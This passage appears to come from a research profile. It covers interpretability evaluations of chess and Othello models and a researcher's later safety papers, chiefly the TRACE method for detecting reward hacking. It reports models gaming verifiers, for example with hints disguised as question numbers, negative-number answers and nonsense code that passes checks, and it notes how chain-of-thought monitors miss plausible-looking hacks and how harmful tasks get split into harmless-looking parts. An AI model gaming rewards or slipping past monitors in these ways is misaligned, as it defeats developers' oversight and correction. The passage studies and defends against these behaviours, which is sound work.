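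So the features seem to depend on the plus sign rather than on the position alone. BSP scores cannot show this, because normal transcripts include the sign whenever there is a check. The comparison with an untrained model did not show it either, since SAEs on that model scored only 0.13 for coverage of check and zero for reconstruction.

The chess model itself did not depend entirely on the sign. Without it, the model's chance of choosing a legal move fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, which Kutasov and Steinberg considered too high for a model that had missed the check altogether. Artificially activating all 30 features made the model more likely to move the king, so the features do affect its behaviour. Kutasov and Steinberg did the work in five days for a training course and warn that their code may contain bugs, but others could easily repeat the deletion test.

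Researchers were still using the Othello model and p-annealing in 2026. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves from how far the model's activations shift between one turn and the next. They measured success as the probability that a random illegal move gets a higher score than a random legal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The raw activations reached about 0.68. Of eight kinds of SAE, including standard and gated SAEs with p-annealing, the gated type without p-annealing did best, at about 0.75. The method's advantage in coverage therefore did not make it the best choice for this task.

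Cao and colleagues also question how much one can conclude from reading a board out of a model. They cite research on an Othello model, trained on championship games, that could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. They argue that a model can choose legal moves and contain a readable board while relying largely on memorised patterns. A high reconstruction score therefore shows that the SAE has kept information about the board, but not that the model uses that information consistently.

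In a master's thesis on a smaller, 6 × 6 version of Othello, Zhang (2026) fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the game, to predict when each feature would be active. Coverage works in the opposite direction, starting with a property and finding the single feature that fits it best. A feature that represents a combination of properties can score well with Zhang's method but would score lower on coverage. In the first layer, 58.1% of the features had an F1 score above 0.99. These features came from transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. The tree still relies on properties that a researcher has chosen, which is also one of the main limits of the 2024 metrics.

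In their conference slides, Karvonen and colleagues named better evaluations for natural language as a next step. Karvonen, Rager and Marks worked on this with other researchers. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* lists two of their later papers. One tests SAEs by using them to erase chosen concepts, and the other presents SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs on language models. Angell is not an author of either but went on to write another paper with Brinkmann.

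## What has Angell worked on since the doctorate?

After the doctorate, Angell became a postdoctoral researcher at New York University's Center for Data Science, working with the computer scientist He He. Angell (2026), speaking to David Bau's lab on 13 February 2026, still described He He as their postdoc adviser. Angell's web page gives no starting date, but the two were working together by 2025. Their earliest joint paper in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning research, is a workshop paper from that year on monitoring AI agents.

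As of December 2025, Angell's web page listed two research aims. The first is to understand scientifically where and why AI systems fail, so that the findings can guide safety measures. The second is to develop robust ways to evaluate, monitor and detect misuse (people using AI to do harm) and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions).

Angell and He He co-wrote three papers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, by Angell, Jannik Brinkmann and He He, links how well jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) transfer between models to how similar the models' internal representations are. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, whose first author is Chen Yueh-Han, tests a separate monitor that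 follows a conversation to catch harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts. The third paper is about models that cheat during training.

Only the jailbreak paper studies what happens inside models. Angell told Bau's lab that even in that paper, the group did not use the more sophisticated interpretability techniques that might explain the mechanism in detail. The second paper's monitor reads conversations, and the third paper's method uses a model's written reasoning and answers.

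### Detecting hidden reward hacking

Angell is listed fourth among the five authors on the third paper, *Is it Thinking or Cheating?*, with Xinpeng Wang, Nitish Joshi, Barbara Plank and He He. The AI Safety Fund and Open Philanthropy supported Joshi, Angell and He He, according to the acknowledgements, which don't describe each author's contribution. The group gave a talk on the work in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), an article from MCML, the Munich research centre to which Wang and Plank belong.

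Developers often train a language model on problems whose answers can be checked by a program called a verifier. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. The verifier rewards correct answers, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. Another language model can look for signs of this in the chain of thought, but it may find none if the reasoning looks plausible.

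In one of the group's examples, a horse jumps around a chessboard like a knight and returns to where it started. It earns two carrots each time it lands on a black square and loses one carrot for every jump. Half the jumps land on black, so the horse always breaks even and the most it can earn is 0. The researchers had put "0." at the start of the prompt, where it looked like a question number. The model calculated a profit of two carrots, wrote that such a route was possible, and then gave the maximum as 0, which a reader could easily mistake for a correction.

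The group's detection method, Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE), ignores how convincing the reasoning is and measures how much of it the model needed. Models tend to learn a loophole when using it is easier than solving the problem. A hacking model should therefore be able to earn its reward after writing very little, while an honest one should need most of its reasoning. TRACE tests this in four steps:

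1. It cuts the chain of thought at several points.
2. At each cut, it forces the model to answer immediately. It does this several times and averages the rewards. R(p) is the average reward when the model has kept a fraction p of its reasoning.
3. It plots R(p) against p and takes the area under the curve, ∫₀¹ R(p) dp, as the score.
4. It flags the response if the score is higher than the model's score before training.

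The reward in step 2 comes from the same verifier used in training, so a wrong answer that exploits a fault in the verifier counts as a success.

Here is an invented example with five forced answers at each cut:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model's average reward | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Hacking model's average reward | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

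Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275 for the honest model and 0.9 for the hacking model. With a threshold of 0.35, TRACE would flag only the hacking model. Both models have the same final reward, so comparing final rewards would not distinguish them.

### How well TRACE worked

To test TRACE, the researchers trained models to hack using two kinds of loophole. The first was a hint in the prompt. In mathematics, the hint was the answer disguised as a question number. In coding, the prompt included a correct solution, with instructions not to use it and to admit to any cheating. The second kind was a faulty verifier. The mathematics verifier rewarded negative numbers, and one model worked out an answer of 22 but submitted −22. The coding verifier could pass nonsensical programs full of if-else blocks.

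The models were small by current standards. Most came from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The training sets had 24,379 mathematics problems and 896 coding problems. The researchers also trained honest models for comparison.

To find out which responses were really hacks in the hint cases, they then replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and ran the model again. They labelled a response as hacking if the model had been right with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one, and as honest if it was right both times.

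The competing method was a chain-of-thought monitor, a larger Qwen2.5 model that read each question and response. Its instructions listed six things to consider, such as whether the reasoning was logical and whether it used information from outside the question. The monitor then classified the response as genuine, hacking or unclear. The researchers compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

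In mathematics, *Is it Thinking or Cheating?* reports a gain of over 65% for TRACE over the strongest monitor, a model with 72 billion parameters. In coding, the gain was over 30% against a 32-billion-parameter monitor. The abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points or percentages of the monitor's score. The monitors saw only text, while TRACE could rerun the model, check its answers with the verifier and compare it with an earlier copy. A developer can do all of this during training, so the comparison is still relevant to that use, but someone who sees only finished responses couldn't apply TRACE.

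Real training data would probably have loopholes in only some places, so the researchers also ran a test in which about a quarter of the mathematics problems, all from an Olympiad collection, contained hints. In a similar test, the verifier was faulty for half of the problems. Once a model with 3 billion parameters had begun to hack, TRACE's F1 score quickly rose above 0.8 in both tests, while the monitor's stayed lower.

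The monitor did better when the loophole took some work to use. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a hint such as "12" with a calculation such as "3 × 3 + 3". The model took longer to learn the hack but still earned nearly the full reward. The 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch these hacks because the model had to write out the calculation, but it often missed hacks that used the direct hint. This is a good reason to use both methods. A larger monitor alone may not be enough, since the one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than the one with 14 billion, and stronger hacking models were harder for monitors of every size to catch.

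The group also claims that TRACE can find loopholes nobody knew about. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the disguised question numbers, but it failed to do so when the researchers formed the clusters from the monitor's verdicts instead. However, the researchers told the model in their prompt, which is printed in the paper's appendix, that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. So the experiment shows that TRACE scores separate the two kinds of response well, but it is weak evidence that the method would reveal a loophole nobody had described in advance.

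### Limits and later detectors

A model can get a high TRACE score without exploiting a loophole. If it can answer an easy problem immediately but still writes a long chain of thought, its score rises. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on problems without loopholes and adjusting the threshold. TRACE may also miss later hacks if the model was already using hints before training, because the threshold then starts too high.

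TRACE is also unsuited to multiple-choice questions and other tasks where a model can guess from a short list of answers, because the written reasoning may have little to do with the choice. The researchers acknowledge that their loopholes were simpler than those in real training data. They also expect, though they did not test this, that penalising high scores during training would backfire by teaching models to hack in ways that only work after the full chain of thought.

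MCML tells general readers that a model which can answer correctly early on "likely relied on a shortcut". *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), which presents a related test that needs no reward signal, more cautiously treats early commitment to an answer as grounds for suspicion rather than proof. The second interpretation fits TRACE better, because easy problems can raise its scores.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Songtao Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a later detector that uses the model's internals instead. It computes a gradient for each response, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. It then compresses the gradients and sorts them into two clusters. An expert reads 16 responses from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language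 model served as the expert. Xinpeng Wang is also an author of this paper, but Angell is not.

The gradient method had an F1 score of about 80% on both coding problems and multiple-choice logic puzzles, compared with about 60% for TRACE. Early in mathematics training, before hacking had become dominant, TRACE reached at most 53%. This is well below its scores in the original tests, and suggests that TRACE is less useful for catching a hack as it first emerges. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient method, because TRACE had no expert to label examples and its designers had already said it was unsuitable for tasks such as multiple-choice puzzles. The gradient method also became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks.

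### Measuring rare harmful outputs

In the February 2026 talk, Angell also described a newer project that had taken up much of their effort and that they had submitted to a conference. It is meant to estimate how often a model produces harmful responses too rare to appear in normal testing. If a model gives such a response once in a million attempts, 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss it.

Angell and their collaborators instead sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, and then correct for the alteration. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving response y, and q(y) is the altered model's, the estimate from N samples is

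(1/N) Σ h(y) · p(y)/q(y),

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

As a simplified example, suppose only one response is harmful. The original model gives it once in a million attempts and the altered model once in a hundred. Among 10,000 samples from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.0001, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing by 10,000 gives about one in a million, the original model's correct rate.

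The difficulty is choosing the altered model. If it differs too much from the original, most of its harmful responses will be ones the original would almost never give, and the estimate becomes very unreliable. Angell said the group therefore looks for an altered model that gives enough harmful responses while staying as close to the original as possible.

When someone at the talk asked whether jailbreaks would always be a problem, Angell replied that some vulnerabilities would always remain. Angell recommended combining several imperfect safeguards: removing harmful knowledge from the training data, training the model to behave safely, and using classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. Rare-event estimates could then help developers find the failures that get past all of these safeguards. Angell agreed with a questioner that classifiers offer less protection for open models, because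 anyone who downloads such a model can remove them.
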